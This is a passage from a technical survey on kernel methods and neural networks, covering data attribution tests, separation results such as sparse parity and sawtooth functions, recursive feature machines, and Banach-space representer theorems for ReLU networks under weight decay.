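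Researchers now usually test attribution scores by retraining. They train a model on each of several random subsets of the training data, and rank the subsets by the models' outputs. The linear datamodeling score compares this ranking with a ranking by the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) reports results for language models trained on 100 subsets for each data set. Scores from earlier methods based on internal representations had low correlations with the outputs of the retrained models. This is consistent with the earlier point that removing an example's term from an expansion differs from retraining without the example.

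*Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, runs the same test with hundreds of retrained models. For models too large to retrain that often, it instead offers a test of how well the scores retrieve training texts that logically imply a given fact.

This test assumes that the effects of examples add up, so even a good score leaves out interactions between them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the output is 1 if the training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, and is 0 otherwise. Starting from the full set, deleting any single group changes nothing. Adding these effects predicts that deleting groups 1 and 2 together also changes nothing, but the output falls to 0.

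### What an expansion with a learned kernel explains

If we may choose the kernel after seeing the predictor, then almost any function is a kernel expansion. Take any f and define

k(x, x') = f(x)f(x').

For any real-valued function f, the product k(x, x') = f(x)f(x') is a kernel, because the sum Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j f(x_i)f(x_j) equals (Σ_i c_i f(x_i))², which is never negative. If f(x_1) is not zero at some training point x_1, then f has the single-term expansion f(x) = k(x, x_1)/f(x_1). This holds even if f is a formula that someone wrote down without any training. So being a kernel expansion for some kernel does not imply that a network stores its training examples or compares new inputs with them.

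The guarantees for fixed kernels also fail for the kernel k(x, x') = f(x)f(x'). Suppose f takes only the values ±1 and has memorised 10,000 coin-flip labels. Its norm in the RKHS of k is 1, and k(x, x) is 1 everywhere. With these values, the norm bound for the hinge loss would give an error rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence, but the true rate on new coin flips is 50%. The bound doesn't apply here because it requires us to choose the kernel before seeing the labels, and this kernel is built from an f that was fitted to them.

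An expansion is therefore informative only if we know the kernel independently of the function it is supposed to explain. For a homogeneous network, the NTK at the final weights does not fully meet this requirement. Although we compute it from gradients, it always contains a copy of the trivial kernel. We can split each gradient ∇f(x) into a part along θ and a part orthogonal to it. Because θ·∇f(x) = κf(x), the parts along θ contribute κ²f(x)f(x')/‖θ‖² to the kernel. At a stationary point with weight decay, the weighted sum of the training gradients is a multiple of θ, so the orthogonal parts cancel in the expansion and the trivial part alone reproduces f. In the example f(x) = abx, the trivial part is the whole kernel at such a point.

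A match between the network and its final-NTK expansion thus confirms that training has reached a stationary point, but not that the kernel is a meaningful measure of similarity. The cancellation does constrain the training data, which must satisfy one equation for each weight, and Haim and colleagues recovered images by solving those equations.

A better reply to the triviality argument is that some learned kernels can be computed without first training the network they describe. The infinite-width equations of Lauditi and colleagues take the data, the architecture and the training settings as inputs. Their solutions predicted the test loss, the internal similarities between examples and the distribution of hidden-unit inputs in networks trained separately. These predictions could have been wrong, unlike an expansion built from the finished network's outputs, which matches the network by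 construction.

Fitting new coefficients for the initial and learned kernels tests whether the learned one predicts better. *Gradient Kernel Regression* (Calder, 2021) makes this comparison for a small convolutional network trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, using 1,000 training examples and 100 of them as centres for the kernel functions. Regression with the kernel at random weights was already about 99% accurate, and training the network did not improve the kernel. A second test added new layers to a pretrained ResNet-50 to tell birds from cats. The kernel from the untrained new layers gave the best accuracy, and training made it slightly worse. But the ResNet's lower layers had already learned their features from millions of images, and separating 1 from 7 is an easy task. In the experiments on dogs and horses described earlier, the NTK's test error kept falling as the network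 trained.

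## Tasks on which fixed kernels need far more data than networks

Experiments on images compare networks with particular kernels, so a better fixed kernel might still match the networks. Separation results rule this out for some families of targets. Each result shows that a network, trained or fitted in a specified way, learns every target in a family from few examples, while every kernel method in a specified class needs many more.

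Some separation results describe the network that gradient descent produces. Others describe the best function in a class of networks, which a learner might find only by searching the whole class. If a result covers only the best function, gradient descent may still fail to learn the same targets.

### Sparse parity and the dimension argument

In the sparse parity problem, an input is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1, and all 2^d lists are equally likely. The label is the product of s of the signs, and the learner does not know which ones. The number of possible targets is N = d!/(s!(d − s)!), which grows like d^s for fixed s. With d = 30 and s = 4, N is 27,405.

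Any two of these targets are uncorrelated. Multiplying them cancels the signs they share and leaves a product of other signs, which averages zero. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, uses this to bound what any fixed kernel can learn. A kernel expansion on n training points lies in a space of at most n dimensions. Let u_1, u_2, … be an orthonormal basis of that space, with the average of a product as the inner product. The closest function in the space to a target χ has squared error

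1 − Σ_j ⟨u_j, χ⟩².

Now add up the sums Σ_j ⟨u_j, χ⟩² over all N targets. Because the targets are orthonormal, each u_j contributes at most 1 to the total, so the total is at most n. Therefore

average squared error ≥ 1 − n/N.

An error of at most ε on every target requires n ≥ (1 − ε)N. With 10,000 examples, d = 30 and s = 4, the average error is at least 0.64, compared with an error of 1 from predicting zero everywhere.

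The argument holds for any coefficients, even ones that depend on the true target. It also holds if the learner picks the training inputs, as long as it does so before seeing any labels. Hsu points out that picking inputs this way greatly helps other algorithms, which can then learn sparse parities from a number of examples polynomial in s and log d.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) states the bound for the smaller of the number of examples and the number of features. A linearised network has one feature per weight, so it needs on the order of d^s weights as well as d^s examples.

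The bound holds on average over the N targets. The kernel χ(x)χ(x') learns its own target χ from a single example but cannot learn the others. For a rotation-invariant kernel, such as the NTK of a fully connected network, all N targets are equally hard, so the bound applies to each one.

### How networks learn sparse parities

Trying all 27,405 products of signs on just 25 random examples would almost always identify the target. A wrong product matches each example with probability ½, so the expected number of wrong products that fit all 25 is 27,404/2^25, or less than 0.001. This result concerns the best function in a class, found by exhaustive search.

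Gradient descent has a harder task. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that with noisy gradients it needs a number of steps that grows like d to a power proportional to s, whatever the architecture. They also explain how it can find the relevant inputs at all. Take a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x), with every weight equal to 1, and train it to increase the average of y·f(x). The gradient for weight i is the average of

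y·x_i·(1 if the signs add up to at least 0, and 0 otherwise).

If x_i is one of the s relevant signs, multiplying y by x_i cancels it and leaves a product of s − 1 signs. Otherwise y·x_i is a product of s + 1 signs, which is usually less correlated with the sign of the sum. For d = 5 and s = 2, the gradient is 0.1875 for the relevant inputs and −0.0625 for the others, so one step separates them. The difference shrinks like d^(−(s−1)/2) as d grows, and detecting it above the sampling noise requires about d^(s−1) examples.

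Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn a sparse parity with a width that depends on s but not on d. Their theorem shows that the network needs far fewer features than a kernel, but not that it needs less data, because each training batch uses on the order of d^s examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that sign stochastic gradient descent matches the known lower bound for methods that learn from noisy averages.

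The evidence that networks need less data is mainly experimental. Barak and colleagues trained networks with weight decay on fixed training sets much smaller than d^s. The networks first memorised the examples and only later generalised. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) presents a theory that closely predicts the sample size at which trained networks switch from high to low error on this task. Moderate noise in the training updates reduced that sample size.

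Changing the distribution of inputs makes the problem much easier for gradient descent. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses an odd number s of relevant signs and makes them all equal in half of the examples. In those examples the label equals each relevant sign. Over all examples, the average product of the label with a sign is therefore ½ if the sign is relevant and zero otherwise, so the first gradient step picks out the relevant inputs.

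Daniely and Malach prove that gradient descent on the expected loss trains a two-layer network of polynomial size to a small error. By contrast, suppose a linear predictor uses M fixed features with values between −1 and 1, and its weight vector has norm at most B. For some target, its hinge loss is at least

½ − √M·B/(2^s·√2).

Either M or B must therefore grow exponentially with s. This separates gradient descent from fixed features, but it does not show that the task needs a network, since checking each input's correlation with the label would also find the relevant inputs.

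### Fixed features and a single neuron

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) shows that fixed features can fail on a much simpler target, a single ReLU neuron max(0, w·x + b) with normally distributed inputs. They consider predictors of the form Σ_i u_i f_i(x), where the r features f_i come from a distribution that does not depend on the target. Kernel expansions have this form, because the functions k(·, x_i) depend only on the training inputs.

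For any such distribution, as long as the features are not exponentially large, there is a neuron with ‖w‖ = d³ that is hard to approximate. With high probability, a squared error of at most 1/50 requires

r·max_i |u_i| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. The proof adds up about 6d² neurons with the same weights and different offsets b to make a triangular wave. A wave in a random direction is almost uncorrelated with any fixed function, so the features cannot match a typical wave unless they are very numerous or have huge coefficients. If they could approximate every neuron accurately, they could approximate the waves too.

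The bound still allows a small number of features with exponentially large coefficients. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that this exception was unnecessary, and *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) removed it.

The theorem concerns very accurate approximation. Dividing the target by d³ gives a neuron with weights of norm 1 and an allowed squared error of 1/(50d⁶), which is 0.00000002 for d = 10. The result that gradient methods can learn the neuron is also narrow, because it relies on earlier proofs in which the model being trained is itself a single neuron, and most of those proofs leave out the offset b. For a neuron with weights of norm 1 and no offset, Ghorbani and colleagues note that about d log d examples suffice, whereas rotation-invariant kernels still have nonzero error when the number of examples is any fixed power of d.

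*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) shows a gap in data requirements between kernels and larger networks. The target depends on one direction u, with half of its variance in a quadratic function of u·x and half in a polynomial of degree p. A network trained by gradient descent needs about d² examples, because the quadratic part lets it find u, and it then only has to fit a function of one variable. Rotation-invariant kernels need about d^p examples because of the polynomial barrier described earlier. In experiments with 100 and 1,000 hidden units, the network learned the whole target, but random features and the NTK learned only the quadratic part.

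### Sawtooth functions and depth

The separations so far depend on the input having many dimensions. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) instead keeps the input on a circle and varies the depth of the target. Its main example starts with a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function L times produces a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers and two units per layer can represent the sawtooth exactly, so each extra layer doubles the number of peaks while adding only a few weights.

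The same function is very complex under the NTK, as measured by its norm. On the circle, the NTK's eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and the eigenvalue at frequency j falls like 1/j², so each doubling of the frequency multiplies the squared norm by four. Ganguli and Constantinescu conclude that NTK regression needs at least on the order of 4^L examples. They compare this with the minimax sample size, which is the number of examples the best possible method needs for the hardest function in a class of networks. For the class containing the sawtooth, that number is between L³ and L⁴, up to constants and logarithms.

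The figure of 4^L may be too high, because the proof takes a bound for the hardest function with a given norm and applies it to the sawtooth. About 2^L waves have frequencies no higher than the sawtooth's main frequency, so the learning-curve formula used earlier suggests that about 2^L examples are needed. This is still exponential, but ignoring constants, 2^L overtakes L⁴ only when L passes 16.

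The sawtooth result separates the NTK from the best possible method, so it is not evidence in favour of gradient descent either. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried several architectures and optimisers, and for L of about 5 or more, no trained network did better than predicting the average value.

They therefore tested gradient training on sparse parity, comparing a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden units to the NTK of a four-layer network. In the table, predicting zero gives an error of 1, and the fourth column gives the lower bound 1 − n/N from the dimension argument.

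| Signs, d | Relevant signs, s | Examples, n | Lower bound for the kernel | NTK error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | None | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 50 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

Ganguli and Constantinescu summarise the advantage as four to six orders of magnitude, which fits the results for 30 signs with at least 5,000 examples. With 50 signs, the advantage is one to two orders of magnitude. In the second row, where n exceeds N, the NTK has begun to learn.

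The network had no such advantage on smooth targets. Both methods quickly learned cosine waves with one to five half-periods. With 50 examples of the slowest wave, the network's error was 2.5 × 10^(−6) and the NTK's was 3.4 × 10^(−5). With 5,000 examples, the NTK's error was lower, at about 10^(−11) compared with 10^(−7) for the network.

### Theories of hierarchical learning

Some recent theories explain how networks could learn deep targets by building simple functions on top of one another. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies problems with many labels arranged in levels. Each label in the first level is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in the inputs, and each later label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial in labels from earlier levels. Daniely proves that a residual network, trained one layer at a time, can learn all the labels from a polynomial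 number of examples without being given the level of each label. Earlier proofs covered only targets that very shallow circuits can compute.

However, each training example must include all of its labels. Suppose the labels include the input signs and the products x_1x_2, x_1x_2x_3 and so on. Each product is an earlier label times one sign, so even the product of all d signs is learnable. A fixed kernel without the intermediate labels would need on the order of 2^d examples to learn every possible parity. Given those labels, a quadratic kernel applied to the previous level's labels could learn each step too, so much of the benefit comes from the extra labels.

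Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, do not need intermediate labels. They analyse a simplified limit of training in which the initial weights are very small and the layers learn one after another. If z(x) is the current representation of x, the next layer computes the matrix

C = (1/n) Σ_i y_i z(x_i)z(x_i)ᵀ

and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. It projects z(x) onto these directions, applies a random nonlinear map and passes the result to the next layer.

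When z(x) = x and the label is x_1x_2, the average of C has only two nonzero entries, which link x_1 and x_2, so its leading eigenvectors involve exactly those two inputs. When the label is x_1x_2x_3x_4, every entry averages to zero, so the first layer receives no useful signal. Depth helps only when each stage of the target can be detected as a simple correlation in the current representation.

Dandi and colleagues prove an analogue of the representer theorem, showing that each selected feature is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, x_i), where k is the kernel of the current representation and the x_i are the training inputs. The labels determine which features to keep, so each layer has a new kernel adapted to the task. On CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, the procedure was more accurate than layer-by-layer gradient descent when data and training time were limited.

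### Recursive feature machines

Kernel researchers respond to these separations by arguing that kernel methods can learn features too. The dimension argument requires the n functions k(·, x_i) to be independent of the target. If the kernel depends on the labels, so do those functions, and the bound no longer applies.

*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network whose target depends on one direction of the input. After one large gradient step, the network's hidden-layer kernel is approximately the original kernel applied to inputs stretched along that direction, which suggests how to change a fixed kernel.

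The recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, stretches the inputs directly. It uses the kernel

k_M(x, x') = exp(−γ√((x − x')ᵀM(x − x'))),

where γ sets the width and M is a matrix that weights the input directions. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel, and fit the training data.
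2. Compute the gradient of the fitted predictor with respect to the input at every training point.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices. This average becomes the new M.
4. Refit the predictor with the new kernel, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the predictor's gradients at two training points are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their outer products are [[9, 3], [3, 1]] and [[9, −3], [−3, 1]], and the new M is their average, [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. A difference of 1 in the first input coordinate now counts as a distance of 3, while the same difference in the second still counts as 1. The next kernel is more sensitive to the first coordinate because the predictor varied more with it.

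Each refit is ordinary kernel regression with a fixed M, so the representer theorem applies. The theorem does not cover the choice of M, because updating M is not part of a minimisation over one RKHS. Repeating the update is not guaranteed in general to improve the predictor. If the first fit depends mostly on irrelevant inputs, the update can reinforce that dependence. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) gives theoretical support for the case where the target depends on only a few inputs.

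Radhakrishnan and colleagues based the update on a pattern they found in trained networks. They propose that, for a layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They prove the relationship only in special cases, such as training one layer at a time under simplifying assumptions.

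They then compared classifiers on the same 121 tasks, which consist of tables of data rather than images or text:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel | 83.8% |
| NTK | 82.7% |
| Random forest | 82.0% |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 81.8% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

The Laplace kernel is the same method without the reweighting, so learning M added 1.6 points on average. The benefit was generally greater on larger data sets. The fixed Laplace kernel already beat the neural network, so feature learning explains only part of the method's advantage on these tasks.

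The effect was much larger in an image experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues. They added a small star to 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks, and the star's colour indicated the class. The first fit classified every training image correctly but only 55.8% of test images. Repeated reweighting concentrated M on the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 100%. A real data set might contain a similar shortcut that is absent when the classifier is used, and reweighting would then make the classifier worse.

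A single M also cannot represent features that matter only for some examples. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the training data with a tree. At each branch, it fits a preliminary predictor, takes the leading eigenvector of the predictor's average gradient outer product, and splits the data at the median along that direction. It then trains a separate recursive feature machine on each final group, typically of at most 60,000 examples. In one synthetic test, the sign of one input determined which three other inputs affected the target. *xRFM* split on that input first and learned the right three for each half.

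The tree also makes large data sets manageable, because no Gram matrix has to cover all the examples, and training time grows like n log n. xRFM includes the ridge penalty λ, tries several kernel shapes and keeps the iteration with the best accuracy on held-out data. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular data sets, it had the lowest overall error on the 100 regression tasks among 32 methods, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. It ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. It also beat ordinary kernel ridge regression and the original recursive feature machine on most of the regression data sets.

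## Representer theorems for neural networks themselves

A recursive feature machine alternates between fitting coefficients and changing its kernel. A neural network with one hidden layer learns its features (the neurons) and their coefficients together. The classical representer theorem does not cover this kind of learning, but other representer theorems do. They replace the RKHS with a larger space whose norm favours functions built from few neurons.

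### Why a Hilbert norm does not suit learned neurons

Imagine a hidden layer that contains every possible neuron. The network is then

f(x) = ∫ p(w, b) σ(w·x − b) d(w, b),

where σ is the activation function and p(w, b) is the output weight of the neuron with weights w and offset b. Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding neural networks with reproducing kernel Banach spaces*, compare two ways to measure the size of p when w and b are bounded. The integral of p² leads to an RKHS, whose kernel is the integral of σ(w·x − b)σ(w·x' − b) over all neurons. The integral of |p| leads to a larger space that is not a Hilbert space.

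The two measures give very different values for a single neuron. To imitate one neuron, p has to equal 1/ε on a region of volume ε and zero elsewhere. The integral of |p| is then 1 for any ε, but the integral of p² is 1/ε, which goes to infinity as the region shrinks. A squared penalty therefore favours spreading the output weight over many neurons. This fits the earlier result that even one ReLU neuron is hard to approximate with fixed features.

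To include single neurons exactly, we let p have positive weight at a single point. The norm of f is then the smallest total absolute weight of any collection of neurons that produces f. The result is a reproducing kernel Banach space (RKBS), in which |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ times a constant that depends on x. Its "kernel" is σ(w·x − b), a function of an input x and a neuron's parameters (w, b). It is generally neither symmetric nor positive semidefinite, so it is not a kernel in the sense used so far.

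Changing the norm has a similar effect on ordinary kernel functions. In the two-point example, with kernel 2^(−(x − x')²) and inputs 0 and 1, suppose both labels are 1. The RKHS solution has coefficients (2/3, 2/3), whose absolute values sum to 1.33. A single kernel function centred at ½ fits the same labels with a coefficient of 1.19, the smallest possible sum when the centres can be chosen freely. Bartolucci and colleagues point out that the centres in such a solution need not be training inputs.

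### Weight decay as an ℓ1 penalty

Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, leads to a norm of this type for ReLU networks. Take a network with an additional affine part u·x + s,

f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x − b_j) + u·x + s,

and penalise λ Σ_j ½(v_j² + ‖w_j‖²), leaving the offsets b_j and the affine part free.

Multiplying w_j and b_j by a positive number c and dividing v_j by c does not change f, but changes the penalty. Since ½(a² + b²) ≥ |ab| for any real numbers a and b, each neuron's share of the penalty is at least λ|v_j|·‖w_j‖, with equality when |v_j| = ‖w_j‖. For example, a neuron with v = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2 contributes 34λ. Rescaling with c = 2 makes both equal to 4 and reduces the contribution to 16λ.

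At a minimum, every neuron is balanced in this way. We can then rescale each w_j to length 1 and move its old length into the output weight, a_j = v_j‖w_j‖. The penalty becomes

λ Σ_j |a_j|,

the ℓ1 norm of the output weights. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove that the two training problems are equivalent in this sense. With the hidden layer frozen, the same weight decay would be a squared norm, as in a kernel method.

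### At most n neurons

The ℓ1 penalty also limits how many neurons we need. Suppose a network with more than n neurons minimises the objective. Each neuron's outputs at the n training inputs form a vector of length n, and more than n such vectors are always linearly dependent. So there are numbers d_j, not all zero, such that changing every a_j to a_j + t·d_j leaves the training predictions unchanged for any t.

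The sum Σ_j |a_j + t·d_j| is linear in t until some coefficient reaches zero. Its slope must be zero, since otherwise a small step in one direction would lower the objective. We can therefore change t until a coefficient reaches zero, remove that neuron, and repeat until at most n neurons are left. The free affine part can account for d + 1 of the n dimensions, where d is the input dimension, so the limit drops to n − d − 1.

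Parhi and Nowak prove the corresponding theorem for a space that also contains infinitely wide networks. They define the penalty using the Radon transform, which integrates a function over hyperplanes, rather than using network weights. With n examples and d input variables, some minimiser among functions with finite penalty and at most linear growth is a ReLU network with at most n − d − 1 neurons plus an affine function. For 1,000 examples and ten input variables, 989 neurons are enough.

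The theorem requires distinct training inputs that determine an affine function uniquely, and a total loss that is strictly convex, lower semicontinuous and coercive, meaning that it grows without limit as the predictions do. The squared loss qualifies, but the logistic loss is not coercive. Because the affine part is not penalised, the logistic loss has no minimiser if an affine function separates the two classes, as in unpenalised logistic regression.

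Bartolucci and colleagues prove a version for any continuous activation function, without the affine part, in which n neurons are enough. To guarantee that a minimiser exists, they penalise neurons with extreme weights or offsets more heavily. One of their choices for ReLU networks multiplies a neuron's penalty by 1 + b², where b is its offset, so a neuron with offset 3 is penalised ten times as much as one with offset 0. *Representation Costs in Data Science* does not require the loss to be convex, but still requires coercivity.

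### Comparison with the classical theorem

| | Kernel method | Two-layer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Strictly increasing function of the RKHS norm | ℓ1 norm of the output weights |
| Form of the solution | Sum of at most n functions k(·, x_i) | Sum of at most n neurons, plus an affine function |
| Centres | The training inputs | Unknown directions and offsets |
| Minimisers with this form | All | At least one |
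| Remaining problem with a convex loss | Convex | Generally nonconvex |

The classical proof projects f onto the span of the data, which never increases the norm. Without an inner product, there is no such projection. Bartolucci and colleagues show that we can still split the space into a part with at most n dimensions and a part that does not affect the training predictions. But adding an element of the second part can lower the norm, as a step orthogonal to the data lowered the ℓ1 norm in the earlier example with x = (2, 1).

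The computational benefit is also smaller. With a fixed finite list of candidate neurons, choosing the output weights is a convex problem, but a list that covers all directions closely becomes enormous in high dimensions. Training the directions as well makes the problem nonconvex. Bartolucci and colleagues therefore describe their theorem, which puts an upper limit on the width a network needs, as having conceptual rather than immediate computational consequences.

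The norm also limits overfitting. For inputs of length at most 1, Parhi and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity of networks with Σ_j |a_j| ≤ B by 2B/√n plus a term for the affine part. The first term is twice the earlier bound for an RKHS with k(x, x) ≤ 1, and the bound does not depend on the number of neurons. A single neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 has a norm of at most 1 in this space, whatever the input dimension, but the RKHS of a rotation-invariant kernel cannot represent it with a similarly small norm.

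### A one-dimensional example

With one input variable, the penalty is the total variation of the slope f', which is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the kinks of a piecewise-linear function. Take the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, and require an exact fit. The average slopes between neighbouring inputs are −1, 0 and 1, so the slope must change by at least 2 in total. Several functions achieve this minimum:

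| Function | Kinks | Prediction at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x + max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) | At 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 − x + 2·max(0, x − 1.5) | At 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The same lines outside 1 to 2, and (x − 1)(x − 2) between them | None | −0.25 |

The first function joins the points with straight lines and uses two neurons, the limit of n − d − 1. The second uses one neuron, with its kink at an input outside the training set. The third is curved between 1 and 2, so it needs infinitely many neurons. All three fit the labels with the same penalty, and so does any weighted average of them. The theorem guarantees that a minimiser with at most two neurons exists, but it does not determine the prediction at 1.5.

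Squaring the second derivative instead gives the smoothing-spline penalty, which is a Hilbert-space penalty except that it does not penalize straight lines. The unique solution is a cubic spline with knots at the training inputs, and it predicts −0.15 at 1.5.

The same ambiguity remains with the squared loss when λ is between 0 and 1. The fitted values are then 1 − λ/2 at the outer inputs and λ/2 at the inner ones. At λ = 0.2 they are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and we can again connect the middle two with a flat line, a single kink or a curve. For λ of 1 or more, the solution is the constant ½ and uses no neurons.

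Parhi and Nowak prove that, for a wide enough network, any global minimiser of the weight-decay objective also minimises the function-space objective. Training may stop at a point that is not a global minimum. For example, the gradient is zero when all the neurons' weights and offsets are zero and the affine part is the constant ½. At λ = 0.2, the objective at this point is 1, while the minimum is 0.36. Small random weights allow gradient descent to leave this point, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will reach a global minimum. Even if it does, the starting weights and the optimiser can affect which of the minimising functions it finds.

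### Deep networks with weight decay

Some simple functions are outside the two-layer space. For example, the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x_1| − |x_2|) has an infinite two-layer penalty, but a three-layer network computes it exactly. The first layer produces the absolute values and the second applies the outer maximum.

*Representation Costs in Data Science* studies ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with L layers, where the penalty is λ/L times the sum of squared weights, again excluding offsets. A function's cost is the smallest value of this penalty, divided by λ, among the networks that produce it, and this definition extends to limits of networks. If the loss is lower semicontinuous and coercive, some minimiser over the whole function space is a network with at most n² units in each hidden layer.

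As in the two-layer case, every global minimiser of ordinary weight-decay training also solves the function-space problem, provided each hidden layer has at least n² units, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is a million units per layer, so the guarantee does not cover most practical networks. The analysis is independent of the optimisation algorithm, so it does not show that gradient descent finds a global minimiser.

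Depth changes how the penalty grows as a function is scaled up. To double the output of a network with L layers, we can multiply every layer's weights by 2^(1/L), which multiplies the penalty by 2^(2/L). This doubles the penalty for two layers but multiplies it by only about 1.41 for four.

In a linear network of depth L, the penalty on a matrix is the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With L = 4, the matrices [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] each have a penalty of 1. Their average has two singular values of ½, so its penalty is 2·√½, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore not a norm, since the average of two matrices of norm 1 has norm at most 1. As L grows, the penalty approaches the rank of the matrix, so deeper linear networks are more strongly biased toward low-rank solutions.

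*Representation Costs in Data Science* proves that the set of ReLU networks with cost at most 1 is also nonconvex if the networks have more than two layers, at least two inputs and two outputs, and a set of possible inputs with nonempty interior. The function space is therefore a quasi-Banach space, in which a weaker inequality replaces the triangle inequality. Whether some ordinary norm is equivalent to this cost is an open problem.

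### Other function spaces for deep networks

Another approach starts by choosing a convenient function space for deep networks instead of deriving one from weight decay. *Neural reproducing kernel Banach spaces and representer theorems for deep networks* (2024) builds a space from vector-valued measures and shows that regularised problems have finite networks among their solutions. The training problem then determines the widths, but the bound on them can grow by a factor of n from one layer to the next.

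Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025), in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, obtain a smaller bound. Composing two shallow networks puts a linear layer between them that a standard deep network does not have. They avoid this extra layer by composing the kernels of the two spaces instead of the functions. The resulting space contains every deep network. Conversely, on a set of n data points, every function in the space equals a deep network with at most n units in each hidden layer.

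The resulting representer theorem gives a solution with at most n(n + 1)(L + 1) parameters for n examples and depth L, or about four million for 1,000 examples and L = 3. But the theorem uses a different norm from weight decay, so minimising the usual training objective does not in general solve the same problem. Heeringa and colleagues also note that the finite problem is nonconvex even for shallow networks, and that least squares cannot solve it.

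de la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco (2026), in *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks*, keep the architecture fixed and ask when a Banach space has a representer theorem at all. In a Hilbert space of functions, continuous point evaluation is enough. They show that it is not enough in a Banach space, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for spaces built from a feature map. If the conditions hold, a solution is a finite kernel expansion. Fixed-architecture networks give rise to spaces of this kind, but the results concern functions of smallest norm, and the paper explicitly leaves out the behaviour of training algorithms.

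### Learning the function on each connection

We can also keep the layers of a deep network and learn its activation functions. Michael Unser's *A Representer Theorem for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) penalises the total variation of each activation function's slope. Piecewise-linear activations with learned kinks can then attain the minimum, as in the one-dimensional example.

Chen, Zhong and Ma (2026), in *Wahkon*, use a Hilbert norm for the same purpose. In their network, each unit is a sum of one-variable functions of the units in the previous layer, and every such function φ belongs to an RKHS. Training minimises the squared loss plus a weighted sum of the squared norms ‖φ‖². Chen and colleagues assume that a minimiser exists and prove that each of its functions then has the form

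φ(t) = Σ_i c_i k(z_i, t),

where z_i is the output that the preceding unit produces for training example i.

This result follows from applying the classical projection argument to one φ at a time, with the rest of the network held fixed. The projection leaves the outputs of φ on the training examples unchanged, so all later layers stay the same. Every minimiser therefore has this form, which is not true in the ℓ1 results.

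After the first layer, however, the kernel centres are the learned outputs of earlier layers. In a network ψ(φ(x)) with training inputs 0 and 1, if φ(0) = 0.3 and φ(1) = 0.8, then the centres for ψ are 0.3 and 0.8. These centres change when φ does. We can compute the first layer's Gram matrices before training, but the later ones depend on coefficients learned during training.

The theorem reduces the search to n coefficients per connection, one for each training example. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 55 connections, so 1,000 examples give 55,000 coefficients. If we fix the lower layers, fitting the last one is ordinary kernel ridge regression, which Chen and colleagues solve exactly at every step. They train the lower layers with gradient updates on a generally nonconvex objective.

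The algorithm searches only over these coefficients, so the network has the form in the theorem throughout training, and having that form is no evidence that training has found a global minimum. Chen and colleagues' error rates apply to a minimiser of the full objective, which the trained network may not be. Their trained networks still outperformed standard neural networks and NTK methods in simulations and in predicting cell-surface proteins from RNA, so training can find useful solutions without a guarantee that they are optimal.
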